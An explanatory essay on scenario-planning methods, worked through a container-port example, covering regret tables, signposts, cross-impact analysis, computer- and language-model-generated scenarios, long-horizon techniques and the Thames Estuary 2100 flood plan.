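Wind-tunnelling means testing each strategy against every scenario. In its simplest form, according to Wright and colleagues, a team gives each strategy a number of ticks or crosses in each scenario. Chermack describes an American wildlife agency whose staff rated the utility of ten strategies as high, medium or low in four scenarios. Three strategies, including a search for new sources of revenue, rated high in all four. These ratings are not surprising, because the staff had drawn up the list by looking for strategies that would help across the scenarios. Changes to water infrastructure gave a more informative result, rating high in one scenario and low in the other three.

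Combining ratings across scenarios can also hide what the test found. In another of Chermack's cases, an oil and gas company rated the risk and benefit of each option for financing a project in Venezuela on a scale from 1 to 10. In the harshest scenario, the recommendation was to delay or abandon the project, but the combined ratings for all the scenarios still pointed to three financing options. Chermack concedes that "averaging averages" can cause problems and tells readers not to follow the results blindly.

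The port can go beyond ticks and estimate a payoff for each option in each scenario. These twelve estimates have to be rough. Wack found in his French experiment that working out four scenarios in as much detail as an ordinary plan would almost quadruple the work. Shell later relied on flexible simulation models and specialists who could assess an alternative quickly.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the port's net gain or loss over twenty years, in millions. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how far that payoff falls short of the best one available in the same scenario.

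| Option | High trade, strict rules | High trade, lax rules | Low trade, strict rules | Low trade, lax rules | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large expansion | 100 (0) | 140 (0) | −60 (60) | −40 (45) | 60 |
| Staged expansion | 70 (30) | 90 (50) | −10 (10) | 0 (5) | 50 |
| Waiting | 10 (90) | 20 (120) | 0 (0) | 5 (0) | 120 |

If trade is high and rules are lax, for example, the large expansion earns 140 and the staged one 90, so a board that staged would have a regret of 50. A board that waited would have a regret of 120. One way to choose, called minimax regret, is to take the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Here that is the staged expansion, at 50, against 60 for the large expansion and 120 for waiting. Staging is a robust strategy in the full sense of the term, since it does tolerably well in all four scenarios and is the best choice in none.

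The rule treats a missed gain as exactly as bad as a loss of the same size, which a board may not accept. The regret for waiting comes entirely from missed profits, and these may matter much less to a port with large debts than losing 60 would. If the board compared only the worst payoff for each option, it would wait, because waiting never loses money. The rule also counts only the greatest regret for each option and takes no account of how probable each scenario is, so some planners prefer to weight the scenarios by probability.

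The basic procedure also needs a single number for each outcome. A port's managers care about jobs and air quality as well as profit, and the procedure has no way to trade one off against another. Wright and colleagues describe scoring methods that do this by giving each objective a weight. An early version assumed that the weights were the same in every scenario, which caused problems in practice, but letting them vary means asking managers for many more judgments. The same review cites three cases in which analysts showed managers the regret for each option in every scenario as guidance and left the choice to them, which seems the right way to use it.

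### How the choice of scenarios can decide the answer

Suppose someone persuades the port's team to drop the scenario of low trade with strict rules as implausible. The greatest regret for the large expansion then falls from 60 to 45, while for staging it stays at 50, so the decision rule now selects the large expansion. Dropping any one of the other three scenarios would have left staging ahead. A director who wants the large expansion could therefore change the result by disputing the plausibility of one scenario, without disputing any of the payoffs.

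Adding a scenario can also change the answer. In a fifth scenario, for example, a rival port across the border takes most of the traffic. The large expansion then loses 200, the staged one loses 125, and waiting costs nothing. The greatest regret across all five scenarios is now 200 for the large expansion, 125 for staging and 120 for waiting, so under the rule the board should wait.

More oddly, the answer depends on options that nobody would choose. In the original four scenarios, the board could also consider a giant expansion that pays 90 under strict rules and 160 under lax rules when trade is high, and loses 120 and 100 respectively when trade is low. Its greatest regret is 120, so the board would reject it. But it raises the best available payoff under high trade and lax rules from 140 to 160, which raises the regret for staging in that scenario to 70. The greatest regret for the large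 expansion stays at 60, so the board would switch from staging to the large expansion.

The result is also close enough that small errors could change it, and no port can estimate a twenty-year payoff precisely enough to rule them out. If the staged expansion would earn 79 rather than 90 under high trade and lax rules, its greatest regret would be 61 and it would lose to the large expansion.

The table is more useful for improving the options than for choosing among them. Staging does worst when trade is high and rules are lax, presumably because the port is short of berths while it builds the second half. Buying the land and getting the permits now would let the port build faster. If that raised the payoff from 90 to 110, the greatest regret for staging would fall from 50 to 30, giving the board a much more comfortable margin.

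### Choosing signposts

A staged expansion is only worth having if the port can tell when to build the second stage. The team therefore chooses signposts, which are observable events or measures that suggest the world is moving towards one scenario. The port might watch orders for ships that run on clean fuel, votes on carbon charges, and its own container traffic. Each signpost needs a threshold, a date for checking it and somebody responsible. For example, if traffic grows by more than 4 per cent in two consecutive years, the operations director brings the second stage back to the board.

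Chermack suggests writing signals as news headlines, three to five for each scenario in each year, or 60 to 100 for four scenarios over five years. A natural gas company's list included "Tariff tensions with China escalate" and "Your house knows when you’re out of milk". Writing headlines makes people think about what would bring a scenario about, but many of the headlines would make poor signposts. A signpost is informative only if it is much more likely in one scenario than in the others, and tariff tensions could appear in nearly any scenario.

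A deeper objection is that each story describes one route to its future when there are usually several. Trade could fall because of tariffs, a war, a pandemic or cheap robots in local factories. If the port's story attributes the fall to tariffs, its staff will watch tariffs and may miss the other causes. Wright and colleagues conclude that the basic procedure is weak at identifying early signals. They prefer the "backwards logic method", in which planners develop extreme scenarios, trace them back to the events that set them off, and monitor for those events. The port would start from a near-bankruptcy and ask what could have caused it. It should also watch traffic, which would reveal a fall in trade whatever the cause, though with less warning.

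Often nobody watches at all. The same review describes a project in which senior people from several organisations agreed on a list of actions and accepted personal responsibility for them. Months later, there was little or no sign that anyone had followed up. The researchers attributed this partly to pressure of work, but also suggested that the participants, though senior, may not have set policy at the highest level.

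### What is wrong with the matrix, and what planners do about it

The port's two axes are not independent, because strict carbon rules raise freight costs and so reduce trade. George Wright and George Cairns, whose textbook version of the procedure Roth and colleagues quote, advise teams to merge the two factors into one axis if any of the four combinations is implausible, and to use a third factor for the second axis. The port's first axis would then run from high trade with lax rules to low trade with strict rules, and its second might be competition from other ports. UNDP tells teams to look at how the drivers influence one another before drawing the axes, which could make this change unnecessary.

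A team can take merging too far, though, because two factors that usually move together may still diverge, and the unusual combination may be the one that matters. High trade with strict rules is hard to reach without cheap clean fuel, but a port that ruled it out would be unprepared if the fuel arrived. A better test for keeping a combination is whether anyone can write a believable story for it.

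A matrix can also miss surprises, because the team chooses its axes from a list it wrote itself. If nobody had listed the rival port, it would be missing from all four stories. Wack thought that most scenarios merely quantified the "alternative outcomes of obvious uncertainties", such as an oil price of $20 or $40.

Some planners therefore start from the trend. They first write the "surprise-free" scenario, the future that most managers already expect, and then look for ways it could turn out wrong. The port would begin with a story in which trade grows at its usual rate and carbon rules tighten on schedule, then write separate stories about a rival port, a blocked canal or a collapse in demand. None of these stories has to fit into a corner. Wack said that the surprise-free scenario rarely happens, but he considered it essential because managers who find nothing familiar in a set are likely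 to feel threatened and reject all of it. The risk is that they treat the familiar story as the forecast and don't take the others seriously.

Someone still has to think of departures from the trend, so planners look for outside thinkers. Scenario consultants bring in what they call "remarkable people", who have expert knowledge or unconventional but authoritative views about a crucial uncertainty. The port might invite a chemist who works on marine fuels and a furniture maker who has just moved production home. Wright and colleagues also describe a more systematic method, in which insiders and well-informed outsiders rate the same factors. If the insiders rate both the impact and the uncertainty of a factor much lower than the outsiders do, the method treats this as a blind spot, but the insiders may be right. The method also depends on whom the port invites, and people tend to invite outsiders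 they already know.

The matrix has only two axes, so two uncertainties have to represent dozens, and the rest appear only as details in the stories. FoAM, a group that publishes workshop guides, allows teams to use one uncertainty, which gives two scenarios along a line, or three, which turn the matrix into a cube. For more than three, it suggests several matrices. The mobile-network group ended up with twelve scenarios under three themes. Twelve scenarios cover more possibilities, but Wack thought even six were far too many for managers to use.

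Roth and colleagues think the axes themselves are the problem, because the two ends of an axis seldom cover every possibility. They examine a published matrix on digital technology in which one axis runs from laissez-faire policy to a state that actively builds new systems, and note that it omits central planning. They would treat each end of each axis as a separate yes-or-no question. For the port, "strict" and "lax" would stop being opposites, and the team would have to consider a world with strict rules at home and lax ones across the border, where the rival port is. This is a gain, since the original matrix had no corner for that world. But four yes-or-no questions give 16 combinations, and five give 32. Many of them will be impossible or dull, and a group with sticky notes and one afternoon has no good way to sort them.

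## Can scenarios be chosen and tested by computation?

A computer can check thousands of combinations in the time a workshop takes to discuss one, so it can easily handle the 16 or 32 that are too many for a workshop group to work through. Planners use computation to discard self-contradictory combinations, to find the conditions in which a strategy fails and, more recently, to write the stories. This lets them cover many more possibilities, but only those involving drivers and events that somebody has thought to include.

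### Striking out what cannot go together

The simplest method is morphological analysis. Planners list the drivers, give each a few possible states, and check whether each pair of states could exist together. They then keep every combination that contains no incompatible pairs.

*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a real list of this kind, known as a morphological box, which they used with a municipal energy and waste company in Borås, Sweden. It covers seven themes in the future of recycling. Five themes have two states each and two have three, which makes 288 combinations but only 109 pairs of states to check. One theme includes the state "limited reuse and recycling of products", and another includes a state in which materials and products are recycled as far as possible. Ruling out that pair would remove 72 of the 288 combinations.

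Checking drivers in pairs can miss a conflict among three of them. At the container port, any two of strict carbon rules, expensive clean fuel and high trade could occur together. All three together are hard to believe, because the port's story of high trade under strict rules depended on cheap fuel. Morphological analysis still keeps the combination, because no pair in it is impossible.

### Adding up the pressures

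Cross-impact methods use expert judgments of how strongly each state promotes or hinders the others. Gordon and Hayward introduced the first such method in 1968. Critics objected to elaborate calculations based on expert guesses. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes a version that needs only addition. Experts score each influence, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

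The table below gives invented scores for the port. Each row is a cause and each column is an effect. The opposite effect gets the same score with the sign reversed, so cheap clean fuel scores +2 for strict rules and −2 for lax ones.

| Cause | High trade | Strict rules | Cheap clean fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trade | – | +1 | +1 |
| Low trade | – | −1 | −1 |
| Strict rules | −1 | – | +2 |
| Lax rules | +1 | – | −2 |
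| Cheap clean fuel | +2 | +2 | – |
| Expensive clean fuel | 0 | −2 | – |

Planners test a combination by adding up the scores that each state receives from the other states in it. The combination passes if no driver has an alternative state with a higher total.

| Combination | Trade | Rules | Fuel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High trade, strict rules, cheap fuel | High: −1 + 2 = +1; low: −1 | Strict: +1 + 2 = +3; lax: −3 | Cheap: +1 + 2 = +3; expensive: −3 | Passes |
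| High trade, strict rules, expensive fuel | High: −1 + 0 = −1; low: +1 | Strict: +1 − 2 = −1; lax: +1 | Expensive: −1 − 2 = −3; cheap: +3 | Fails |

The second combination, the one morphological analysis could not reject, fails on all three drivers. Failing on any one of them would have been enough to rule it out.

The sums can also reveal indirect connections. Weimer-Jehle gives the example of five acquaintances, each of whom may agree with a statement, disagree or have no opinion. Of the 243 possible combinations, two pass the test. In both, Tom and Ray take the same position, although neither directly influences the other.

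At the port, two of the eight combinations pass: the one in the table, and high trade with lax rules and expensive clean fuel. Every combination with low trade fails. A board that accepted this result would choose the large expansion, which was the best option in both high-trade scenarios, and would lose heavily if trade fell. The fault is in the list of drivers. The port's stories about low trade involved a tariff war and factories moving closer to customers, but the table includes neither. If the planners add a tariff war as a fourth driver, with a score of −3 for its effect on high trade and no influences on it from the other three, four of the 16 combinations pass, and two of those have low trade. Both calculations are correct, so a board could not have discovered the omission by checking the arithmetic.

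Michel Godet's French programs each handle a different part of the work. MICMAC takes a table of which variables influence which and multiplies it by itself to reveal indirect influences, showing planners which variables matter most before they define any states. MACTOR compares the actors' positions on one another's objectives to find likely alliances and conflicts. For SMIC, experts estimate how probable a few events are, both separately and if each of the others happens or fails to happen. The program then adjusts the estimates to obey the laws of probability and ranks every combination of events by likelihood, 64 of them for six events. By contrast, a cross-impact balance uses no probabilities and doesn't analyze the actors' aims separately.

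### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Robust decision making, a method developed by researchers at RAND, starts from a proposed strategy. Analysts run a computer model of the strategy under thousands of different assumptions and mark every run in which it misses its goals. Then, in a step called scenario discovery, they use statistical methods to find a short description of the conditions most of the failures share. That description becomes a scenario, and the planners revise the strategy and run the model again.

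RAND analysts applied the method to the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people, as part of a study that the US Bureau of Reclamation published in 2012. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, above 1,000 feet. Failures to meet this goal were concentrated in futures where the river's long-run average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and its driest eight years averaged less than 13 million. The river had averaged about 15 million over the previous century, so the lake could drop below the target level without a drastic change in the climate. A workshop might have written a scenario about a drier West, but it would have had trouble identifying these thresholds. They also make good signposts, because hydrologists measure the flow every year.

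Scenarios of this kind are specific to the plan they were generated from, because a different plan for the river would fail under different conditions. They are highly relevant to that decision, but a team cannot reuse one set for ten years of unrelated choices the way Shell reused its global scenarios.

People using this method may also mistake a share of runs for a probability. *Strategic Positioning in Tactical Scenario Planning* (Whitacre, Abbass and colleagues, 2009), which deals with military purchases, measures a plan's robustness as the share of scenarios in which it meets its target, weighted by probability where planners have probabilities. Without such weights, the share depends on the range of assumptions tested. Suppose the port's staged expansion fails whenever trade grows by less than 1 per cent a year. If analysts test growth rates spread evenly from −2 to 6 per cent, the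 expansion fails in 37.5 per cent of runs. If they start the range at −4 per cent, it fails in half of them. The 1 per cent threshold is more useful than either share because it is the same in both tests.

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, studied how people respond to scenarios derived from computer simulations. In interviews, experts found traditional scenarios easier to understand and more useful for scoping a problem. They thought the computed ones contained more relevant information and were better for weighing trade-offs. In two experiments, participants liked versions that merged several uncertain inputs into one, which made the description simpler and more accurate, but they liked them mainly when the inputs were similar in kind. For example, a port's board would probably accept a single measure that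 combined trade volume with ship size, but struggle with one that combined trade volume with interest rates. These findings describe people's preferences and don't establish whether the scenarios improve decisions.

### Software that writes the sequence of events

A region of failure or a consistent combination does not describe how events unfold. Automated planning, the branch of computer science that searches for chains of actions, can produce the sequences of events that Kahn had in mind.

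Abdelwahed and colleagues name IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor as the closest system to their own. Analysts draw up a model of causes and estimate how likely each link is. The software searches for the most likely chains of events that would explain the risks the analysts observed, then groups similar chains into scenarios.

Their own program, Polyscene, does not use likelihood. An analyst lists the actors, what each one wants, and the events that could happen, with each event's conditions and effects. The program starts from the situation on a given date and searches every chain of events up to a fixed length, called the budget. It also turns the usual criteria for a good scenario into rules. In a plausible story, for example, every action must benefit the actor, respond to something done to the actor, or prepare for a later action that does one or the other. A relevant story must end with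 a change in something the organisation cares about, and a challenging one must end differently from what the organisation expects. Finally, the program keeps one story for each distinct ending. In a toy version of Shell's 1972 problem, Polyscene returns two scenarios from 14 possible chains of up to three events, counting the empty chain.

The rules are explicit, unlike the criteria used in most workshops, but they are simplistic. A story counts as challenging if it ends with one more war than expected, even if every manager involved has worried about that war for years.

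In the larger example, Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Each of the 15 pairs of countries may be at war or not, which gives 32,768 possible combinations of wars. The model has 65 types of event, from public statements to military attacks, and starts from news reports in the week before 1 January 2021. Limited to five events, Polyscene took 8.4 seconds on a laptop to find eight combinations of wars, which together involved five pairs of countries. By January 2026 three of those pairs had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two pairs (Iran and Ukraine, Russia and the United States) had not, and neither had any of the ten pairs that the program left at peace.

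### What the back-test can show

Five pairs drawn at random from the 15 would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including all three wars. The result is better than chance, but the fair comparison is with an informed guess. By January 2021 Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict for almost seven years, and many readers of the news would have put all three pairs on a list of five. Abdelwahed and colleagues also used Iran and the United States in January 2020 as an example of a pair at war when they set the model's thresholds.

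They also built the model in 2026, when they knew what had happened. They took care to use news and economic data from before the starting date, but they could not remove hindsight from the choice of countries, and five of the six took part in the three wars. An analyst in 2021 could as easily have picked Armenia, Azerbaijan, India and Pakistan. Hindsight could also have influenced which events to include, what each country wants, and what counts as a war. In the check, they counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war, while a war in the starting data required each side to use force at least 280 times in a week. They sensibly present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

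A back-test like this can show that the rules allow what actually happened, and it can expose gaps in the model, but it cannot show that the same people would have built the same model in 2021. To rule out hindsight, they would have to fix the model, publish a set of scenarios now, and later compare it with what happens.

Scenarios also match outcomes more easily than the events that lead to them. In the scenario that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for support against Russia. A planner who took signposts from that scenario would have watched for talks between Ukraine and Iran. The number of matches also depends on how many events the program can use, since it found five combinations of wars with four events and eleven with seven.

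The supply-chain example contains a clearer miss. Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled disruptions on four shipping routes, using 17 types of event, and asked whether each route would close, whether container ships would divert, and whether a manufacturer would have to stop a production line. The Suez scenarios included the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. They also included a blocked canal with ships diverting, as happened when the *Ever Given* ran aground in March 2021, but the researchers do not count this as a success because they had used the grounding to set their thresholds.

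The set left out the outcome that mattered most to manufacturers, a stopped production line. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin stopped work at European plants because parts and materials were late. In the model, a manufacturer stops a line only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock, which already exceeds the budget of five events. The Suez set still has the same three outcomes when the budget is raised to seven.

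The set also included the Red Sea diversion but gave the wrong cause. In the scenario, something blocks the Suez Canal and the authorities clear it, whereas ships were actually diverted because of a series of attacks. For the Panama Canal, the program again used a blockage, though the real cause was drought, and it sent ships around South America. The shipping company Maersk instead moved some of its cargo across Panama by rail. The model had no railway, so it could not have produced that scenario with any budget.

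### Scenarios drafted with language models

Specialists take a long time to build a model like this, whereas using a language model takes only a written request. Practitioners differ in how much of the work they leave to computers.

In Borås, ten managers chose the scenarios themselves, in two groups that each picked one state from every theme in the morphological box. A facilitator entered the choices into ChatGPT, which drafted the stories while the managers listened to a presentation. The groups then discussed what each story would mean for the company. They had picked the same state in four of the seven themes. Both assumed, for instance, that the city would recycle as much as possible. The managers therefore explored only two similar combinations out of the 288, although Persson and colleagues had also prepared two scenarios in advance.

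Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, automated nearly the whole process. One language model played five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated panel chose 15 drivers with three states each, argued about how each state affected the others, and filled in a cross-impact matrix of 1,890 scores. A program then simulated 10,000 paths to 2050, and the language model, now playing ten stakeholders, chose one of four candidates. People designed the procedure and could have intervened at any stage, but did not. Readers can look up the argument behind any score in the transcripts, which total more than 250,000 words. Few human panels allow this.

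When one model plays all five experts, their opinions are not independent, even if they argue, so their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right. The obvious check would be to give the same 15 drivers to a human panel and compare the two matrices. Ross and Ross also warn that a scenario can pass the consistency test and still make a poor story. In the path their panel chose, public acceptance of the transition falls between 2045 and 2050 because of a random draw. Nothing else in the scenario explains the fall, so a writer would have to invent a reason.

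Few studies have measured how machine-assisted scenario work compares with unassisted work, and those that have mostly count outputs or record opinions. Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, ran four-hour workshops with 32 managers at three Taiwanese firms. One firm used whiteboards and sticky notes, and the other two used an assistant built on Google's Gemini. The firm without the assistant listed 14 driving forces and seven strategic options, while the other two averaged 25.5 driving forces and 12.5 options. Each firm wrote three scenarios. With only one workshop without the assistant and two with it, differences between the firms could easily explain the results. The reported significance levels are also too favourable for the test Wu used.

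Longer lists may also contain different kinds of risk. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) applied a futures wheel, an exercise in which participants write down the consequences of a change and then the consequences of those, to four uses of AI, including a toy and a chatbot that imitates a dead relative. Simulated participants produced more society-wide risks. The 42 human experts named fewer risks, usually narrower ones, but raters judged them more likely. Part of the gap may come from the procedure, because the software filtered the simulated participants' output for society-wide risks. Even so, the result suggests using simulated participants to draft a list and asking people to judge which risks on it are likely.

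A set of scenarios can be poor even when each one looks fine on its own. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, Kozachek (2023) asked 42 specialists to judge one-sentence scenarios about Europe, some from public reports and some from language models. The specialists could not tell them apart, and on average rated the human ones as the least human. But the 1,080 human sentences contained 4,002 different words, while the same number from GPT-4 contained 2,261. GPT-4 also wrote almost the same sentence about hydrogen for 2030, 2040 and 2050. These models are long out of date, and newer ones may not repeat themselves so obviously. Researchers should still compare whole sets, since planners use scenarios in sets.

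When another language model judges the scenarios, it may rate them as more plausible than workers do. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), researchers generated 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when AI agents take over tasks at work. Workers rated a sample of them at 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility, while an AI judge gave the full collection 4.81. The AI judge gave a lower rating than the workers for usefulness, at 3.38 against 3.70.

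The clearest gain so far is in labour. Queensland University of Technology's *Outsmarting uncertainty* reports a pilot that produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four with 60 to 70 per cent fewer staff hours. These are the university's own figures. Desouza's *Human machine collaboration for strategy foresight* describes a project in which an Australian state government used language models to process data and generate scenarios, but human experts still had to validate and oversee the results.

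### What managers learn when a computer does the work

Doubling the number of scenarios may not help managers, who, by Wack's account, struggled with six. Planners can use a wide range of scenarios to choose a good small set, but giving managers the whole range would burden them.

Managers may also learn less if they take no part in choosing the scenarios. Persson and colleagues argue that people who help create a scenario feel that it is theirs and are more likely to act on it. They add that ordinary projects often fail to involve people in this way too, because consultants collect ideas in a workshop and later return with finished stories. If a language model drafts the stories during the workshop, managers may be more involved in the writing than before. But if the model also chooses the drivers and scores their effects, managers lose the arguments in which they find out that they disagree.

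This is hard to avoid with large matrices. The port's three drivers need only 12 scores, which a board could settle in an afternoon. Germany's 1,890 scores, at a minute each, would take a human panel more than 31 hours, which is more time than most executives would give. Managers could sensibly score a small matrix themselves and have a computer work out what their scores imply. If it finds that low trade is impossible, someone on the port's board will probably object and point to tariffs as a reason it could happen.

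## How do planners think about horizons of thirty years and more?

The port's board looked twenty years ahead because its new berths would take that long to build and pay off. But a quay can stand for a century, and a city's flood defences affect where people live for even longer. Planners with such long horizons mostly keep the steps they use for shorter ones. Hines writes in *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight* (2026) that practitioners are coming to agree on the basic steps of a project while inventing new ways to carry them out. Some of these new techniques suit the long term better than a two-by-two matrix.

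### Why a longer horizon is harder

Over longer periods, more things can go wrong. In 1990, Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues were advising the US Department of Energy on a nuclear-waste site that people must not disturb for 10,000 years. In *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, they suppose that the site stays safe only if a series of independent events all go right, each with a 99.9 per cent chance. With 100 events, the chance that all go right is 90 per cent. With 1,000, it is 37 per cent.

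Institutions and values change too. The same team looked back as far as it had to look forward. About 225 years earlier, the eastern United States was a group of English colonies, and some of today's countries already existed. Hardly any political institution has survived from 1,100 years ago, though the Catholic Church has. Ten thousand years ago, people were only beginning to farm. The team thought it was reasonable to extrapolate over the shortest of these periods but not the longer ones. Some members expected the waste to become a valuable resource fairly soon, in which case people would dig it up on purpose.

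Feedback on scenarios this long-range comes too late to be of much use. A fifty-year-old planner who writes a scenario for 2070 will probably never find out whether it was right, whereas a weather forecaster can check her forecast the next day.

Economists usually discount later benefits, counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, preventing £1 million of flood damage is worth £744,000 today if the flood would come in ten years, £412,000 if it would come in thirty, and £52,000 if it would come in a hundred. At 1 per cent, the last figure is £370,000. Over a century, the choice of rate can therefore matter more than the choice of scenarios.

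### Working back from a future that people want

In backcasting, planners choose an end state they want and work backwards to the present. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed it for horizons of 20 to 100 years, mainly for national problems of environment and development. Planners describe the end state, ask what would have to be in place shortly before it, and repeat the question until they reach a step someone can take now. They then look for obstacles along the way.

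Suppose the port wants every ship it serves in 2060 to run on clean fuel. If ships last 25 years, shipping lines must stop ordering oil-burning ones by 2035. They won't do that unless they can refuel clean ships at the port, so it needs tanks and a supplier by 2035, permits several years earlier, and a plot of land now. Backcasting produces this list of deadlines, whereas the port's matrix showed only whether clean fuel arrived.

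A weakness of backcasting here is that the port cannot tell shipping lines what to order. Saglietti (2026) repeats an old argument for the method, that the future depends on choice as well as likelihood. That is truer for a national government than for one port. In its guide to backcasting, New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) tells planners to explore a range of possible futures in a separate exercise first, because otherwise the future they want may be little more than an extension of the present. On that advice, backcasting supplements a set of scenarios rather than replacing it.

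The Three Horizons framework also includes a future that people want, but focuses on the untidy period before it. In *Three horizons*, Sharpe, Hodgson and colleagues (2016) presented it as a practice for bringing about deep social change, and found little research on such practices. A group first describes the first horizon, which is the present system, and why it is failing. It then describes the third horizon, the system it would like to see, and looks for small examples that already exist. The second horizon is the transition between them, with many new ventures that may help bring about the third horizon or merely keep the first one going.

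The port's first horizon is oil-burning ships, its second includes a terminal for liquefied natural gas, and its third is clean shipping. The terminal would make the air cleaner, but it would also give the port a reason to defend fossil fuel for another thirty years. Cables that supply electricity to ships at the berth would be useful in either the old system or the new one. A matrix cannot show this distinction because it describes four finished worlds rather than the competition between old and new systems. The framework helps less when people disagree about the third horizon, as dock workers and residents well might.

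The University of Dundee's *How to engage in thinking about Transformative change* says that the 2016 paper draws on facilitators' experience. It lists uses ranging from youth leadership in Palestine to working patterns in health services. Such wide use suggests that groups find the framework helpful, but does not show whether it improves their plans.

### Futures that a team would not think of by itself

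Jim Dator, a futurist at the University of Hawaii, noticed that most images of the future fall into four types. In continued growth, the present economy keeps expanding. In collapse, it breaks down. In discipline, people accept strict limits to preserve something they value. In transformation, technology or a change of outlook makes society hard to recognise. Workshops that use these types begin with the group's history, which FoAM advises tracing "back to the beginning" where possible, and then turn to its present. Participants explore all four futures before they say which they would prefer.

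For the port in 2080, continued growth means larger ships and more berths. Under collapse, dredging stops and the channel fills with silt. Under discipline, the government rations freight and the port handles mostly food and medicine. Under transformation, households make most goods themselves, and the port imports raw powders or nothing. The last three are more extreme than any of the port's four original stories. The port's team built its matrix from driving forces it had listed itself, whereas a team using Dator's types has to consider collapse even if nobody wants to mention it.

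Because the four types are the same for a port, a church or a forest, the team has to do more work to make them relevant to a decision. FoAM's *Four Generic Futures* warns that the stories can become clichés unless the facilitator is careful and the group knows its subject well.

The political scientist Sohail Inayatullah developed causal layered analysis, in which a group examines how people talk about a problem before writing any scenarios. *Causal Layered Analysis* (Inayatullah, 1998) distinguishes four layers. The "litany" is the official or popular version of the problem, made of headlines and trends. Beneath it are the social causes, then the worldview that makes those causes seem natural, and finally a myth or metaphor. The group works down through the layers, changes something near the bottom, and works back up to see what kind of future follows.

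At the port, the litany might be record queues of lorries. The causes include factories that hold almost no stock and a shortage of rail lines. The worldview is that more trade means progress, and the metaphor is the port as a "gateway to the world". If the group instead thinks of the port as a harbour, a place of shelter, it may write a scenario in which the port stores goods against shortages and earns money by being reliable. The matrix had trade volume as an axis but did not cover why anybody wanted more trade.

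Groups have no rule for telling when they have found the right metaphor, and two groups could easily find different ones. According to Metafuture, a website that Inayatullah runs with Ivana Milojević, governments, companies and cities have used the method successfully since the late 1980s, but this is a developer's account of his own method. Researchers could give the same material to several groups separately and see whether they reach similar layers.

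Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of any of these four techniques with a two-by-two matrix. Researchers could do this without waiting thirty years. They could assign similar groups to different techniques, give them the same long-term decision, and ask outside experts which groups found important possibilities that the others missed. The result would not show who was right about the future, but it would test the main advantage claimed for these techniques.

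### The Thames Estuary: deciding by water level

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river that close to keep very high tides out of London. Together with walls and embankments along the estuary, it protects about 1.4 million people. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 to decide how and when to replace or improve these defences as the sea rises.

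According to London Climate Change Partnership (2021), the planners began with many options and ruled out those that would not control flooding, would cost far too much, or would do unacceptable harm to wildlife or shipping. Four remained for the Thames Barrier: improving it, adding areas to store floodwater, building a new barrier, and building one with locks so that ships could pass while it was closed. The planners set out the sequence of works each option would need and marked the points at which somebody would have to decide, without choosing an option themselves. This approach is called adaptive pathways.

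Some of the works have a measured trigger. London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the trigger for first raising the defences downstream of the Barrier, by 0.3 or 0.6 metres depending on the place. It is based on the water level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, that has a one in 1,000 chance of being exceeded in any year. When that level passes 5.24 metres above the national reference height, the defences have to be raised. Engineers estimate the level from many years of records, so a single bad storm would not set off the trigger.

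This approach spares planners from having to agree on a climate scenario. Pessimists may expect the water to reach 5.24 metres decades sooner than optimists do, but both can accept the same rule for what to do when it does. The approach resembles the port's staged expansion but has better signposts.

The Agency also monitors ten indicators, from river flows to the number of people living on the floodplain. It reviewed them in 2021 and updated the plan in 2023, working with the Greater London Authority, local councils, the Port of London Authority and others. The update changed two of the main dates.

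| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the long-term option for the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option in place | 2070 | 2070 |

The upstream date moved by 15 years even though the sea had been rising at about the rate the original plan expected, according to the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023). The date changed because the Barrier was closing more often. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that frequent closures prevent engineers from maintaining it properly, so it may become less reliable. Higher walls upstream would let the Agency leave the gates open on more high tides. The Agency's press release instead emphasised accelerating sea-level rise and improved climate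 models. The two explanations are compatible, but the first is more instructive because planners who had watched only the sea would have had less reason to change the date.

The plan still requires forecasts. The Agency now allows 30 years between choosing the Barrier's replacement and having it in place, up from 20 in the original plan. At 10 millimetres a year, the sea would rise by 30 centimetres in that time. The longer lead time reduces the benefit of waiting, because whoever decides in 2040 will have to rely on a projection for 2070 and for the life of the structure after that. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives a possible rise of up to 1.15 metres by 2100 in the higher climate scenario.

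The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* confirms that all the options remain open, and the Agency now lists seven. The first review is good evidence that the monitoring works, because it found a problem decades before the old deadline. The method will face a harder test when the government has to choose one option and pay for it. It suits this problem unusually well because sea-level rise is slow and measurable, which is true of few of the port's uncertainties.

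### Buried waste: four teams and 10,000 years

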